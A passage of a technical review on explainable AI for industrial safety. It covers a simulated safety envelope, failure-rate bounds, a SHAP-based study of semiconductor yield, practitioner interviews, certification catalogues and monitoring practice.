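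The team tested the envelope in 10,000 simulated scenarios, counting how many ended safely and how many ended with the task completed. Every countermeasure increased the share of safe scenarios, and combining them was safer than using any one alone. The envelope also sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely on its own. Fraunhofer IKS judged the loss of productivity acceptable, but its project page gives no rates for safety or task completion.

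Even with no failures in 10,000 scenarios, Ladkin's rule would only bound the failure probability at about 3 in 10,000. If each scenario represents one entry into the robot cell and people enter ten times an hour, the upper bound is 0.003 failures an hour, which is 300 times the maximum for SIL 1. The real cell would therefore still need a conventional safety function.

Explanations could be modestly useful alongside such an envelope. They might help engineers find out why the planner keeps proposing movements that the envelope blocks, and a short reason for each stop might make workers less likely to bypass a cautious system.

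### A measured gain in semiconductor quality

Some of the best industrial evidence for an explanation method concerns product quality. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with a manufacturer of high-power semiconductors. They trained a model to relate production parameters to yield, the share of chips that turn out usable, and used SHAP to rank the production processes by importance. They chose improvements for the highest-ranked processes and tested them in a field experiment on one transistor chip. Yield loss was 21.7% lower than the average in their sample.

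For a factory losing 500 of every 10,000 chips, such a reduction would save about 108. The field experiment is direct evidence for the improvements, so accepting them doesn't require assuming that the SHAP ranking was faithful.

The result is not evidence of safety, because yield measures only how many chips the factory can use. A wrong explanation would have wasted some production time and led to a failed trial, but a wrong conclusion about the camera network could expose a worker to a moving arm. A safety case also often depends on rare losses, which have little effect on yield. A defect in one chip in a million would barely change the yield figures, even if it later caused a dangerous failure in a power converter.

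### Who asks for explanations and who checks them

*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports on 36 interviews with employees of Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered industrial automation, autonomous vehicles and related fields. Decker, Gross and their colleagues all worked at Siemens.

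| Who wants explanations | What for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | Debugging a model and tracing its errors | Explanations often don't settle whether the model is ready for deployment |
| Domain experts | Discussing data, features and results with data scientists | The explanation has to use the terms of their own field |
| End users | Learning why a decision or error occurred, especially if they are responsible for it | It is often unclear how much detail they need |
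| Staff who monitor models | Finding the cause and urgency of an incident and what to do about it | People disagree about who should do this job |
| Customers | Choosing between AI products | Trust also depends on brands and business relationships |

Little of the demand for explanation methods comes from safety engineers. Decker and colleagues found that these engineers did not know about the methods. Interviewees said the methods help to find errors, verify safety and support audits, but also indicated that explanations cannot guarantee safety or support a safety claim on their own.

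These findings rest on very few safety and certification specialists. The paper reports two safety engineers and 19 data scientists in its text, but three and 11 in its table. The 19 may be an error, since it is also the table's total for everyone in industrial automation. Including the two certification engineers, four or five participants work mainly in safety or certification, too few to estimate the views of their professions.

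Interviewees disagreed about how certification should work. Some favoured testing a model on data that only the certifier holds, without trying to understand the model's internals. Others expected certifiers to demand that developers understand their models in depth. In that case, either the certifier would apply explanation methods itself or the developer would have to supply the results. Relying on the developer's results is less work for the certifier but lets the developer choose the method and the examples, so the certifier should at least choose some of the test cases.

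It is also unclear from the interviews who checks the explanations. Data scientists rely on domain experts to confirm that a model decides correctly, but this does not test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Decker and colleagues note that without agreed measures of this faithfulness, even data scientists struggle to choose an explanation method.

Data scientists tended to dislike taking responsibility for their models because they found the models hard to test and the risks hard to understand. According to the interviews, explanations could help them identify weak points and partly relieve them of this burden. That relief is justified only if somebody corrects the weak points or formally accepts the remaining risk. Otherwise, explanations such as saliency maps could make developers more comfortable with a model that is still unsafe.

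Views on monitoring were equally divided. Some people wanted to monitor the model, others the data, and still others suggested monitoring only a business measure, such as throughput, for some applications. Monitoring only throughput would be dangerous for the robot cell, because if the camera network stopped detecting people altogether, the arm would never slow down for them and throughput would probably rise.

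Newer work is closer to safety practice but adds little evidence about what assessors accept. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) examines how practitioners handle explainability in requirements engineering (RE), the work of finding out, writing down and checking what a system must do. Participants think aloud while working on Daimler Truck's Active Side Guard Assist, which watches for people and cyclists beside a turning truck. They need at least two years' experience of AI projects and familiarity with RE, but not a background in functional safety. In July 2026, the researchers were still developing a framework from the sessions and had not finished evaluating it with focus groups.

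Specialists from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and the certifier TÜV Nord co-wrote *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024), which uses an explainable neural network to relate requirements for AI algorithms to levels of safety. The explanation helps developers understand how the tool sorts requirements, but it does not show how, for example, a camera network detects people. A developer would still have to check each requirement against the applicable standard, because the tool's recommendation can be understandable but wrong.

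*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit catalogue of TÜV AUSTRIA, an outside certifier. The catalogue covers robustness, fairness, representative test data and monitoring. An auditor can examine all four largely through data, tests and records, so a supplier that spent its whole budget on saliency maps would lack evidence for much of the audit.

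### Monitoring, explanation and safety cases in operation

In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies that turn principles such as safety, fairness and explainability into working practices. They found that existing mechanisms rarely connect signals from systems in operation with development records, human accountability and evidence of compliance. A factory could make one such connection by using an explanation method to investigate an alarm and then updating its safety case with the result.

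The review doesn't count studies that join monitoring, explanation and a safety case, so it cannot give a percentage. The examples it describes mostly join two of the three:

- Jia and colleagues' ventilator study connects explanations to a safety case.
- SMIRK connects a monitor to a safety case, but its models do not explain their outputs.
- A study by Tran and colleagues on industrial fault detection combines monitoring with SHAP and LIME, to distinguish sensor noise from broader drift.
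- A railway study by Zeller and colleagues connects operational monitoring to certification, so that changed conditions can trigger a new safety evaluation.

The selection of studies was also uncertain. Two reviewers read the papers in full and independently decided which to include. Their agreement score was 0.28, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, but another team could reasonably have chosen a different set.

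Nirujan and colleagues cite an analysis by Foalem and colleagues of 85 open-source repositories that use libraries for responsible AI, including the explanation tools SHAP and Captum. Developers mostly logged training metrics, settings and system performance, and rarely kept evidence related to explanations. The repositories were not necessarily for industrial safety systems, so the finding does not show how often factories fail to keep this evidence. But if a factory's engineers used a saliency map to investigate why a system failed to detect a worker, and then discarded the map, they could not later show an assessor what they had relied on.

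Teams also prefer tools that help them immediately. In another study from the review, Zampetti and colleagues analyzed 53,925 open-source repositories and found that simple tools for tracking experiments were far more common than tools for monitoring drift or validating a deployed model. Computing demands do not always prevent drift monitoring. Reda and colleagues built a phishing detection system that tracked changes in SHAP scores alongside statistical measures of drift, and it detected drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. Camera images would require more computing, and the speed does not show how many dangerous errors such a monitor would catch.

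### Certificates so far

In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800. The certificate covers the management processes at the product development and research centre of the Chinese car maker Dongfeng. It shows that a certifier is willing to judge how a company develops AI, but it does not approve a particular network, and TÜV Rheinland does not describe it as based on explanations.

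*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, by Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, examines how a notified body could assess AI safety components under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. (Homologation is formal approval for sale or use.) The team, which includes engineers from the sensor maker ifm, bases this assessment on quality management, risk management and technical documentation. An explanation could form part of the documentation, but a supplier would have to show what it adds to the test results.

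These project records, certifiers' publications and practitioner studies contain no example of a certified industrial product whose approval relied on explanations. They are not a survey of the market, and they do not include the certifiers' databases of approved products, which could contain an example. Even a database entry might not show whether approval relied on explanations, because a certificate can list a product and a standard without the evidence that persuaded the assessor.
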